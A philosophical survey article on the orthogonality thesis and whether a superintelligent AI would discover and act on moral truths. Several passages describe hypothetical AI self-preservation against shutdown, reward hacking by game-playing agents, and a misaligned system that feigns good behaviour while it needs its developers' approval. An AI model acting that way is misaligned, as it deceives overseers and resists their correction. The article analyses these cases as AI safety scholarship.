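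The thesis covers "more or less" any level of intelligence and any goal, so it allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal must also influence an agent's decisions to count as its own, and this may take some intelligence. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid, and can alter itself, will soon make itself stupid.

Bostrom's thesis is also only about which agents are possible, so it is compatible with a strong correlation between intelligence and good goals in the machines people build. Similarly, a car with any top speed can be any colour, but most fast cars will be red if the people who buy them prefer red. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence some particular goal, including one that respects human beings.

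The name "orthogonality thesis" is easy to misread. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that popular answers on a statistics forum take "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated", which would be a much stronger claim than that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal.

In the *Orthogonality Thesis* entry on Arbital, an online reference work about AI, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why mere possibility matters. If the thesis is true, people can build a nice AI, but if they try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

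### Facts and desires

The oldest argument for the thesis comes from Hume. If beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, and intelligence only improves an agent's beliefs and reasoning, then more intelligence won't by itself give the agent new final goals. For example, most people who learn that a mushroom is poisonous won't eat it, because they want to live, but someone who wants to murder a dinner guest might use the same fact to do it.

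Yudkowsky applies this to the paperclip maximiser. It has to work out how many paperclips each plan would produce, and which plan would produce a lot of them. Both are questions of fact, which it can answer without any opinion about what is good. The value of human life plays no part in its calculations, so if it takes a person apart for raw material, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about that value.

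One objection is that this kind of reasoning proves too much. We can imagine a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 as easily as a mind with any goal, yet nobody thinks a mind with that belief could be superintelligent. Yudkowsky replies that bad arithmetic will make an agent miscount its supplies, so its plans will go wrong, while wanting paperclips doesn't make an agent any worse at counting.

Hume's view of motivation is controversial, because some philosophers think that certain beliefs, such as the belief that an act is wrong, can motivate a person without any separate desire. Bostrom describes three ways his thesis could hold even if Hume's view is false. A strong enough desire might override whatever motivation an agent's beliefs produce. Even an extremely intelligent agent might not arrive at the beliefs that motivate on their own. Or a machine might be so alien that it has nothing we would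 recognise as beliefs and desires. The first is the most convincing, because it often happens to people. Many smokers believe they should stop, and this motivates them a little, but they want the cigarette more. There is a separate, large dispute about whether a very intelligent agent would discover what is right and whether that would motivate it.

### One planner, opposite goals

A more direct argument describes a machine whose goal is a separate part. Suppose a simple planning program controls a tractor beside a wood of 100 trees. On each of two days, the program can plant trees, fell trees or repair the tractor. In its present state, the tractor can plant or fell 10 trees a day. After a day of repairs, it can plant or fell 50 a day.

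The program lists the possible plans, predicts how many trees each would leave, and picks the best. "Best" can mean the most trees or the fewest. With either goal, the program is more intelligent if it considers both days together than if it considers only the day ahead.

| Goal | Trees left if it plans one day ahead | Trees left if it plans two days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| As many trees as possible | 120 | 150 |
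| As few trees as possible | 80 | 50 |

A short-sighted program with the first goal plants trees on both days, because a day of repairs adds no trees that day. A far-sighted one repairs the tractor and then plants 50. If we reverse the goal, the short-sighted program fells 10 trees a day, while the far-sighted one repairs the tractor and then fells 50. The search and the predictions are the same for both goals. A programmer can switch the program from planting trees to felling them by changing one instruction, without making it any more or less intelligent.

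Both goals in this example are about trees, which the program already counts. If we wanted it to protect owls, we would first have to teach it what owls are and where they nest. Changing an agent's goal can therefore mean changing its knowledge too. Some designs are also restricted in the goals they can have. Yudkowsky mentions one that can only care about what its own sensors report, so no one could easily make it care about owls rather than pictures of owls. He replies that the thesis requires only that some design exist for each goal, not that one design suit them all.

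Yudkowsky also defends a stronger version, in which an unusual goal adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of achieving it. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make many of them, and we'd remember to eat and to do useful research along the way. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way. It wouldn't need curiosity to do science, as long as it could see that science would eventually lead to more paperclips. We couldn't achieve some goals however much the aliens paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and he doesn't expect an agent to do any better.

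Real AI systems provide some evidence for this separation. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which developers write a rule for awarding points and a system learns by trial and error to collect as many as it can. The same method works with many different rules, including bad ones. Programs that play video games often find a loophole that lets them score without playing properly, and so become extremely good at something pointless, such as moving in circles for ever.

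Dung qualifies this claim. A system that earns points too rarely has nothing to learn from, and nobody knows whether developers could use just any rule for awarding points to train a system that copes with a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If some rules wouldn't work, that would limit the goals a superintelligence could have.

*Orthogonality is expensive* objects on engineering grounds that a planner able to serve every goal equally well takes far more computing resources to run than one specialised for the problems it usually meets. Designers will therefore usually compromise, and a design that keeps the goal completely separate is only one end of the range. This is a good reason not to treat the tractor program as a model of all intelligent machines, but a much weaker reason to think that any particular goal is impossible. A machine could still be specialised for making paperclips,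 and that is the kind of machine we should worry about.

### From ideal machines to real ones

Armstrong gives the most detailed defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals that would cripple any agent that had them, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He then claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He thinks he doesn't need to argue separately for less intelligent agents, because it's always possible to make an agent less intelligent.

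These exclusions do little to weaken his argument. They would rule out a goal that took several planets' worth of material to write down, but the goals that people worry about, such as making paperclips, are simple. The complexity of human values may matter more, because a machine might need to be fairly intelligent before it could have them, while even a stupid one can aim to make paperclips.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI would maximise any reward signal it was given about as well as any agent could, but no real computer could run it. Armstrong therefore imagines a being with similar powers that wants paperclips, and asks it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If it succeeded, such a machine would be possible, even though its designer is not. Anyone who thinks no efficient real-world machine could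 have this goal must believe that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail even if it worked on the problem for a million years with vast resources.

This makes the denial seem far-fetched, but it doesn't prove that the designer would succeed. If a mind with limited computing power could think well only when it had certain motives, even a perfect designer couldn't make it think well without them. Still, it is hard to see why wanting paperclips would stop a mind from thinking well.

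The second step concerns machines about as intelligent as people. Armstrong argues that if we can build these at all, we can probably give them any goal that a human being has had. Human goals already vary enormously, and his examples include religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and "instinctive accountants". He adds that coercion can extend the range, because a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything without becoming less intelligent. A program could work the same way if one part, which needn't be clever, measured progress towards some goal and threatened to erase the other part, which did the thinking. The first part could instead act as an employer that pays wages.

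One weakness of the trick is that a clever prisoner may find it easier to fool the guard than to do the work. Armstrong expects that if the working part were at all like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own and no longer need a guard. That is plausible for people, who often come to care about their jobs, but we can't assume it of a machine.

For the last step, to superintelligence, Armstrong separates two ways the thesis might fail. There might be some goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have, or all such superintelligences might end up with one of a few goals. He thinks the second is very unlikely, and quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The machines would have to end up with those few goals even if their designers knew this would happen and did everything they could to prevent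 it, as criminals might if they wanted a machine with no scruples.

His best argument involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a particular action. If we could build one, we could connect it to an ordinary machine programmed to maximise paperclips. The machine would query the oracle about each plan and choose the one that produced the most paperclips, so the two together would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence can't have this goal must therefore also think that oracles are impossible. But every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be very odd if that ability disappeared whenever the goal changed.

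Armstrong admits that he hasn't proved the thesis for machines that people could actually build, only made it more likely. His case is weaker against the first kind of failure, in which some goals are impossible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took this possibility seriously in comments on Yudkowsky's article, objecting that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high. Perhaps developers can reliably give a powerful machine only goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal. When Christiano imagined the thesis failing, "human values" seemed to him a much more likely exception than paperclips. It is therefore a mistake to hope that the thesis is false, because any goals that turn out to be impossible may be the ones we want.

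### Agents that change their own goals

People sometimes reconsider what they want from life, and one might expect a superintelligence to do this better than we do. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think this shows that the case for worrying about AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence is only skill at achieving given goals. But the machines that people fear are supposed to be better than humans at every kind of thinking, including thinking about whether a goal is worth having.

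Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but asks what standard it would judge them by. While a paperclip maximiser is considering whether to protect ecosystems instead, its goal is still to make paperclips. It will therefore choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be to keep its current goal.

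The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above its obsession with paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, paperclips were never its final goal, which must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admits that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes another part of the reasoning. It argues that an agent need not preserve its ends to be perfectly good at choosing means to them. If so, a superintelligence might let its goals drift, but that gives us no reason to expect them to improve.

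An agent can also sometimes serve its current goal best by changing it. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser starts to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

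*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a less dramatic case. A machine that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep its word once it was powerful. Suppose it would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if it survived, but has only a 10% chance of surviving as it is. Its expected output is then 100 tonnes. If it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and its programmers' wishes, and lets them check the change, it might be sure to survive and make 500 tonnes, which is a better result even by its current goal of maximising paperclips.

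According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually change its final goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of what it wants. A machine far stronger than everyone else has no such reason to change. One that faces a few powerful rivals will probably make some changes. In extreme competition, where falling slightly behind means death, machines might give up nearly everything they once wanted and converge on whatever goals make them the best allies and the most frightening enemies.

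The process can also go badly for the agent. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a goal that values both objects equally so that the other can trust it. They then meet a powerful machine whose goal is to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal too. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. Through two sensible steps, both freely chosen, the original paperclip maximiser has ended up with the goal of ridding the universe of paperclips.

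Miller and colleagues conclude that the thesis is false if it means that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept a weaker version, that nearly any such combination is possible in at least one environment. These cases don't refute Armstrong's version either, since he claims only that such agents can exist, not that they will keep their goals forever. But the cases matter for predictions, because a machine's goals may depend on its intelligence and on the other agents around it, even if no goal is impossible.

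### Does intelligence depend on values?

Heylighen (2026) uses biology to argue against the thesis in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things evolved to survive and reproduce, and their knowledge and values evolved together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is avoiding something unpleasant, but the bitter taste is also a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Animals notice dangers and opportunities and ignore most of the rest, rather than first forming a neutral picture of the world and then deciding what matters in it.

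Heylighen thinks that any intelligence that copes with the real world has to work like this. A game of chess lasts about 60 turns, with around 30 possible moves at each, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible games. No computer could examine them all, and the real world is far more complicated than chess. AI researchers call this the frame problem. An agent needs some way to tell what is relevant before it starts to calculate, and according to Heylighen its values provide this. An agent whose only value was a desire for paperclips would face endless possibilities and be unable to tell which were relevant. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, for instance, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust, software bugs and nesting birds.

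He argues that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, avoid the problem by learning from human writing, from which they absorb both people's sense of what is relevant and their moral values. If you asked one to design the most productive paperclip factory, he says, it would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

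Heylighen is right that an agent can't consider everything, but it doesn't follow that it needs humane values. A chess program also can't examine every game, so it learns which moves look promising. If its developers trained it to lose as quickly as possible, different moves would look promising, and it would be no more overwhelmed than before. An agent needs a sense of what is relevant to its own goal. People build factories without first listing every possible obstacle, and a machine whose goal was to make paperclips could do the same. The frame problem is also just as hard for a machine whose goal is to help people.

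His argument is more convincing as an explanation of why language models usually give decent answers. Even then, the answers depend on how developers train the models. A model trained to continue human writing has also been trained on crime novels, and can produce a convincing villain when the story calls for one. Dung points out that companies also train their language models with reinforcement learning, so the models don't learn only from human texts. Myers and Everett noted that capable models behave differently when users have removed their safety training. Models that learn from people may well tend to pick up human values along with human knowledge, but that doesn't show that intelligence made in other ways would do the same.

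### Neither independent nor tied

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, argues that an agent's values tend to change as it gets smarter, but that different agents' values don't all end up in the same place. Taylor therefore rejects the view that goals are fully independent of intelligence, which implies that becoming smarter would leave an agent's goals untouched. Taylor also rejects the view that intelligence determines goals, which implies that all agents would want the same thing once they were smart enough.

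Some of this change comes from removing contradictions. If someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer, a trader can keep swapping the same three fruits with them until they run out of money. A smarter agent would notice this and fix its preferences. But consistency doesn't determine what an agent wants, since a person could consistently love forests or consistently hate them. Taylor agrees, and this is partly why she doesn't expect all agents to converge.

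She also argues that we can't always separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose two shopkeepers are each deciding whether to stock umbrellas or ice cream. The first thinks there is a one-third chance of rain. She puts a value of 30 on having umbrellas to sell if it rains, and 10 on having ice cream if it stays dry. The second thinks there is an even chance of rain, and values the two at 15 and 10.

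| | Expected value of umbrellas | Expected value of ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| First shopkeeper | 1/3 × 30 = 10 | 2/3 × 10 = 6.7 |
| Second shopkeeper | 1/2 × 15 = 7.5 | 1/2 × 10 = 5 |

Both choose umbrellas, and they would still choose alike if prices changed both their values in proportion. We can't tell from their choices whether the first shopkeeper expects less rain or cares more about selling umbrellas. Intelligence changes beliefs, so if there is no clear line between beliefs and values, we can't be sure that it doesn't change values too. Taylor thinks this is one of her weaker arguments. Over many days, both shopkeepers would learn how often it rains, and the difference in their values would start to show in their choices. The problem is more serious for questions that no evidence can settle.

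Her most persuasive argument is that agents describe their goals in terms of what they think exists, and learning can change what they think exists. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven, then works out that there is no heaven. It can't carry on as before. A goal about paperclips is less likely to run into this problem, but a machine that thinks in terms of fundamental physics might still have to decide what counts as a paperclip. However, many goals survive such discoveries. People who learn that a chair is mostly empty space still want to sit down. Taylor replies that nobody has found a satisfactory general method for translating old goals into a new picture of the world.

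Her rough guess is that intelligence and values are almost tied together, only "3 degrees off", though she admits it is unclear what question this answers. The arguments don't support such a precise figure. The researcher Wei Dai commented that her view makes little practical difference. If superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those values are good, it matters just as much which values they have.

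*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a forum essay, goes further than Taylor. Its author accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but doubts that one would last. It would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact every time its understanding of physics changed radically, while competing against machines that pursued intelligence and power for their own sake, and the author expects those machines to win. One reader pointed out that ants thrive with little intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few clever ones.

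A paperclip maximiser could also pursue intelligence and power as a means to more paperclips, so its handicap might be small. And if it defeated its rivals early, it would face much less pressure to change. The author calls this the strongest objection, and answers that even a machine with no rivals would need to keep thinking hard to stay in control. In any case, the essay gives no reason to hope that intelligence brings good character, since the machines its author expects to win would care about getting smarter and might be completely indifferent to us.

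### Possible and probable

One popular argument for the thesis appeals to the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky points out that if it took a million binary digits to describe a mind, there would be 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, so it would be surprising if none wanted paperclips. This is a reasonable argument that such minds are possible, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how likely we are to meet one. Most books make sense even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish, because authors don't choose letters at random.

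Armstrong writes that AI developers will have particular goals in mind and will probably aim at "a narrow target in the space of goals". For them, he says, the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly says that training a system to be very good at working out means to ends doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or have any aversion to power.

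Developers can fail to give a system the goal they intend. The developers of those video-game programs wanted them to play well, but the programs went round in circles. The developers found out because the behaviour was visible on the screen. A more capable system with the wrong goal might behave as intended for a long time, if it needed its developers' approval to achieve that goal.

Someone who accepts the thesis could therefore still think that nearly all advanced AI systems will have decent goals, or that hardly any will. To decide between these views, we would need to know how training shapes a system's goals and how often training goes wrong.

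## Would a very intelligent agent discover what is right and act on it?

A machine whose developers failed to give it decent goals might still arrive at them by thinking. Many philosophers have regarded wrongdoing as a kind of mistake, and a more intelligent agent should make fewer mistakes. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would realise that it ought to leave forests standing, and would do so.

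The strongest argument for this view has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who grasps a moral truth has at least some motive to act on it.
4. In a sufficiently intelligent agent, that motive would outweigh any motive against it.

If all four premises are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent will do what is right. Häggström calls much the same set of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The argument fails if any premise is false. Someone who thought each premise 70% likely, given that the ones before it are true, should put the chance that all four are true at 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24%. Häggström is sceptical of the claims but doesn't rule them out, so he thinks the possibility that they are true lowers the risk from advanced AI without removing it.

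### Philosophers who think reason leads to morality

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. On this view, a thief has misjudged what is good, much as people misjudge the size of distant things. If so, anyone who knows what is right will do it.

Immanuel Kant based morality on reason, and thought that a rational agent can act from duty even against all its inclinations. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon read him as holding that beings that are more rational have better insight into what is moral and a better motive to do it.

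Myers and Everett cite the more recent philosophers Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau for the view that moral reasons motivate any rational agent who is aware of them. Nagel emphasises the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" If a stranger stands on your foot, you dislike it and also think he has a reason to move. To be consistent, you must accept that you have a reason to move when you are standing on his. Shafer-Landau allows for exceptions, such as a severely depressed person, who may see what is right but feel no motivation to do it.

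### Are there moral truths, and would intelligence find them?

Moral realists believe that there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Their best evidence is that moral disagreements seem to have right and wrong answers. For example, people who defended slavery seem to have been wrong in the same way as people who thought the sun went round the earth. Critics reply that upbringing and evolution can explain why we have such convictions, whether or not they are true.

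Someone who rejects moral realism can still condemn slavery. Häggström quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who isn't a realist but is as certain as any realist that one mustn't stomp on babies. But if there are no moral truths, a machine can't discover them, and a machine that is indifferent to babies isn't making a factual mistake.

Müller and Cannon think that a lack of moral truths would be awkward for people who warn about AI. They say these people would have to admit that human extinction is bad only by their own ethics, and that nobody can discuss whether another ethics is better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that there are moral truths, yet he argues about ethics almost every day.

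Suppose there are moral truths. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hope that moral insight might come from the same ability to reason that we use to work out how to achieve our goals. That seems right for much of ethics, because a better reasoner will notice more consequences and will notice when it applies one rule to friends and another to strangers.

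It is less clear that reasoning can supply the starting point for moral beliefs. Hume pointed out that no set of statements about what *is* implies anything about what *ought* to be, unless we add a value judgment. People start from convictions such as "pain is bad" and correct them as they go, but a machine without any such conviction might have nothing to correct.

Bostrom suggests that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might lack a faculty needed to understand them. Someone born without a sense of smell could become an excellent chemist and learn to predict which compounds other people find disgusting. Similarly, a machine might predict every human moral judgement but lack whatever makes people see the point of them. As with Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays, Bostrom cares only about how well the machine achieves its goals, even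 though a philosopher could say it was not fully rational.

We have little evidence that intelligence leads people to the same moral views. Intelligence was almost unrelated to how people answered the trolley dilemmas. But differences in intelligence between people may be too small to tell us much about a mind far more intelligent than ours.

### Gewirth's attempt to prove it

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to avoid the problem of starting points by arguing, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), that any agent is committed to morality simply because it acts. Here is roughly how his argument applies to a paperclip maximiser. The machine acts for a purpose, so it must regard that purpose as worth pursuing. It can't pursue anything without some freedom and well-being, so it must hold that others ought not to take these away, which amounts to claiming a right to them. It can base that claim only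 on being an agent with purposes. People are agents with purposes too, so it must grant them the same right or contradict itself.

Gewirth called the conclusion the "principle of generic consistency", which tells agents to act in accord with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) proposes using this principle to make advanced AI safe. Gewirth's argument assumes only that an agent acts with purpose and reasons about consequences, and any advanced AI would do both.

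The weak step in Gewirth's argument is from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player has to protect her king to win, but she isn't claiming that her opponent has a duty to leave it alone, or committing herself to protecting her opponent's king. A defender of Gewirth would answer that an agent can't seriously accept that others are entitled to stop it from acting at all. But the paperclip maximiser needn't accept or deny this, because it can try to prevent interference without having any view about whether the interference would be wrong.

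Kornai acknowledges that he has yet to show that the argument is conclusive. He hopes to turn it into a formal proof that a computer can check, so that it would apply to every possible machine, however intelligent. He compares this to the problem of squaring the circle, which is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians have proved this impossible, so we know in advance that no superintelligence will do it.

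Even if the proof succeeds, the comparison with the impossibility of squaring the circle fails, because an agent could still violate a right. Gewirth's theorem would establish only that an agent who does so is being inconsistent. Kornai acknowledges this difficulty, remarking that we constantly meet agents who live and function in a state of self-contradiction. He also worries that machines might not recognise people as agents of the relevant kind, just as people have often failed to recognise one another.

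Myers and Everett also associate Gewirth's principle with the AI researcher Mark Waser, but Armstrong describes Waser's argument as a separate one. Waser thinks that certain moralities are "attractors", towards which any AI will tend if it starts under some mild constraints, just as rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. This is a prediction about how machines will develop, and a machine that started without those constraints might not end up with one of these moralities.

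### Knowing what is right and not caring

Motivational internalists accept the third premise. Externalists believe that the motive comes from something other than the moral judgement, such as sympathy or a desire to be good. On their view, someone who lacked that motive could judge an act to be wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it.

Philosophers use the word "amoralist" for someone who knows what is right but is not moved to do it. Imagine a loan shark who understands why it is wrong to ruin a family over a small debt. He could explain it to students and correct their mistakes, but he collects the money anyway. Such a person seems possible, and psychopaths may come close to real examples.

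Internalists usually reply that the loan shark doesn't really judge his conduct to be wrong. By "wrong" he means only "what other people call wrong". This may save internalism, but it doesn't make machines safer. If nobody counts as grasping a moral truth until it moves them, a machine could know all the facts and follow all the arguments without grasping it. We would still need a reason to think that intelligence would lead the machine to be moved by that truth, and the internalist hasn't given one.

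Hume's followers would say that intelligence alone can't make an agent do what is right, because an agent's reasoning only serves the desires it already has. Nobody expects a cruise missile to refuse to explode because people will die, and Armstrong asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. A smarter missile would be better at finding its target and might be better at predicting how many people the explosion would kill. On Hume's view, that prediction wouldn't change what the missile does unless it had a desire to which the deaths were relevant.

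Müller and Cannon accept that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but they object to assuming it. They note that many traditions in ethics deny this is possible, so anyone who relies on the possibility should defend it. That is a reasonable demand on someone trying to prove that AI is dangerous. But someone who tells us not to worry, because the machine will see what is right, relies on the claim that moral insight brings moral motivation, and has at least as much to defend.

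### Can a machine think about its goals and keep them?

Müller and Cannon mainly object that the case for fearing AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could escape human control would need what they call general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. They think the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle in order to win the war.

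Müller and Cannon's best example is a future machine that plays the board game Go and will do anything to win. People who worry about AI imagine it deciding to rob a bank so that it can bribe its opponent to lose, or thinking "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". They don't imagine it thinking "Keeping a promise is better than not keeping it", or "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought but not the second. They ask why a machine that can think of robbing a bank couldn't also ask whether winning matters.

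Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could consider any thought that a person can, including thoughts about promises. But considering a claim is different from accepting it. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping promises is not better when the number of wins stays the same, and an intelligent Go player will reject the claim that it is.

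We might tell the machine that we mean something else by "better". Häggström imagines explaining to it that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. The machine can see that this is true, but it would probably respond "Yes, but so what", because it cares about Go, not the Ten Commandments. It has reflected on its goal and kept it, because it judged the goal by that same goal. So the machine is generally intelligent by any ordinary test but still dangerous.

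Müller and Cannon's own example of a general supports Häggström more than it supports them. The general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, but she never asks whether the war is worth winning, so she is flexible only about means. Their example of an adult who lets a child win at chess, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, supports them better, although the adult already cares about the child.

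Their strongest evidence is that people sometimes seem to change what they ultimately want after thinking about it. Häggström suggests that this comes from confusion. We aren't sure what our final goals are, so we try out different ones until one feels right, and other people can easily influence us. He compares a superintelligence that never wavers from its goal to a heroin addict who robs his mother for the next dose. Nobody would call the addict's single-mindedness a higher form of intelligence, but it is hard to argue him out of it.

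This reply works for a machine with one clear final goal. A machine with several vague and conflicting goals would be more like us, and thinking might change what it pursued. What it came to pursue would depend on what it cared about at the start. Reflection might well strengthen a vague goal of not causing pain, but it is hard to see how it would create a goal involving other people if the machine started with none.

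### Do ethics professors behave better?

One test of whether studying morality makes people act on it is the conduct of ethics professors, who spend their careers on moral arguments. If grasping moral truths strongly motivated people, and if ethicists grasped more of them, ethicists should behave better than similar people who study something else.

For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors at universities in five American states. They sent questionnaires to 980 people in 2009 and 573 responded, of whom 198 were ethicists, 208 were other philosophers and 167 were professors in other departments. The professors first rated how good or bad various acts were, then answered questions about their own behavior.

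| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Rated not being an organ donor as bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Were organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Rated giving 10% of one's income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

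The ethicists had the most demanding opinions on all three subjects, but they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue in the survey. The researchers also offered half the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they returned the questionnaire. The ethicists' response rate was 59% with or without the offer, while the other philosophers' rate rose from 59% to 67% with it.

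The survey relied mostly on people's own reports, and professors may overstate how well they behave. But Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some of the answers by sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students and counting the replies. More than 80% of each group thought it bad to ignore such emails, and about half of each group claimed to answer every one. Those who disapproved of ignoring students replied to 63% of the messages, compared with 61% for those who didn't disapprove.

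A second paper, *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014), combines this survey with other research. It pools 17 measures, including whether philosophers voted, phoned their mothers, paid their conference fees and took their rubbish with them when they left a lecture. Across about 18,000 observations, ethicists broke the relevant norm 20.8% of the time and non-ethicists 21.1%. The true difference plausibly lies between 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour and 0.8 points against them. Ethicists clearly did worse on only one measure, the return of library books, though students borrow ethics books too. Of the ethics books that were off the shelves, 8.5% were missing or long overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books.

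Most of these duties are small, and some are debatable. Schwitzgebel and Rust admit that they chose what was convenient to count and didn't look at whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or are better at resisting a false ideology. Ethicists might also have started out worse than other people and improved until they were average. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, say only that their results challenge the idea that explicit reasoning has great power over people.

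Moral opinions may still affect conduct. Of the 60% of ethicists who thought eating meat was bad, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. Among professors outside philosophy, the figures were 23% and 51%. If the ethicists had followed their opinions as closely as those professors did, about 34% of them would have eaten meat that evening (60% × 23% + 40% × 51%), which is close to the 37% who did. So the ethicists' opinions may have influenced them about as much as the other professors' opinions did. Some of the link could also run the other way, since people who enjoy meat have a reason to persuade themselves that it is harmless.

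More than a quarter of the experts who had concluded that eating meat was wrong had eaten it at their last evening meal. A moral judgement may still give people *some* motive, but these figures are strong evidence against the idea that they usually act on that motive.

The ethicists were probably no more intelligent than their colleagues, so the research is about moral expertise and can't settle what effect greater intelligence would have. A paperclip maximiser's goal of making paperclips works like an appetite that never weakens, so it could keep the machine from acting on its moral conclusions, even though the machine has no appetite for meat and doesn't get tired.

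### What a moral argument needs

Muehlhauser and Helm say that a machine's optimisation power gives us no reason to think it will be "amenable to moral argument". We can see what else it would need by looking at how a successful moral argument works. In 1972, Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that they ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that they should therefore also give money to save children dying far away, because distance makes no moral difference.

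Some readers have changed their lives because of this argument. It can move them because they already care about the child in the pond, and it persuades them that the distant child is no different. A machine that cared about neither child could check the reasoning, agree that the two cases are alike, and let both children die. Intelligence lets an agent extend a concern to new cases, but the agent must have that concern first. The concern needn't be a complete morality. A dislike of others' suffering, or a wish to be able to justify oneself to them, might be enough.

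The concern also has to be strong enough to compete with the agent's other goals, as the ethicists' dinners show, and the agent has to be willing to let an argument change what it pursues. Bostrom mentions that an agent's final goals could include goals about its own character, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. A machine that wanted to do whatever is right, and knew it was unsure what that was, would have good reason to listen to moral arguments, and its intelligence would help it tell good arguments from bad ones. For such a machine, the philosophers' optimism might well be justified.

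Even Waser doesn't rely on reasoning alone. *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* considers whether designers should require a machine to have moral emotions that it can change no more than people can change theirs. These emotions would stop the machine from reasoning its way out of kindness, but they might also stop anyone from persuading it to correct a moral mistake that its designers had built in.

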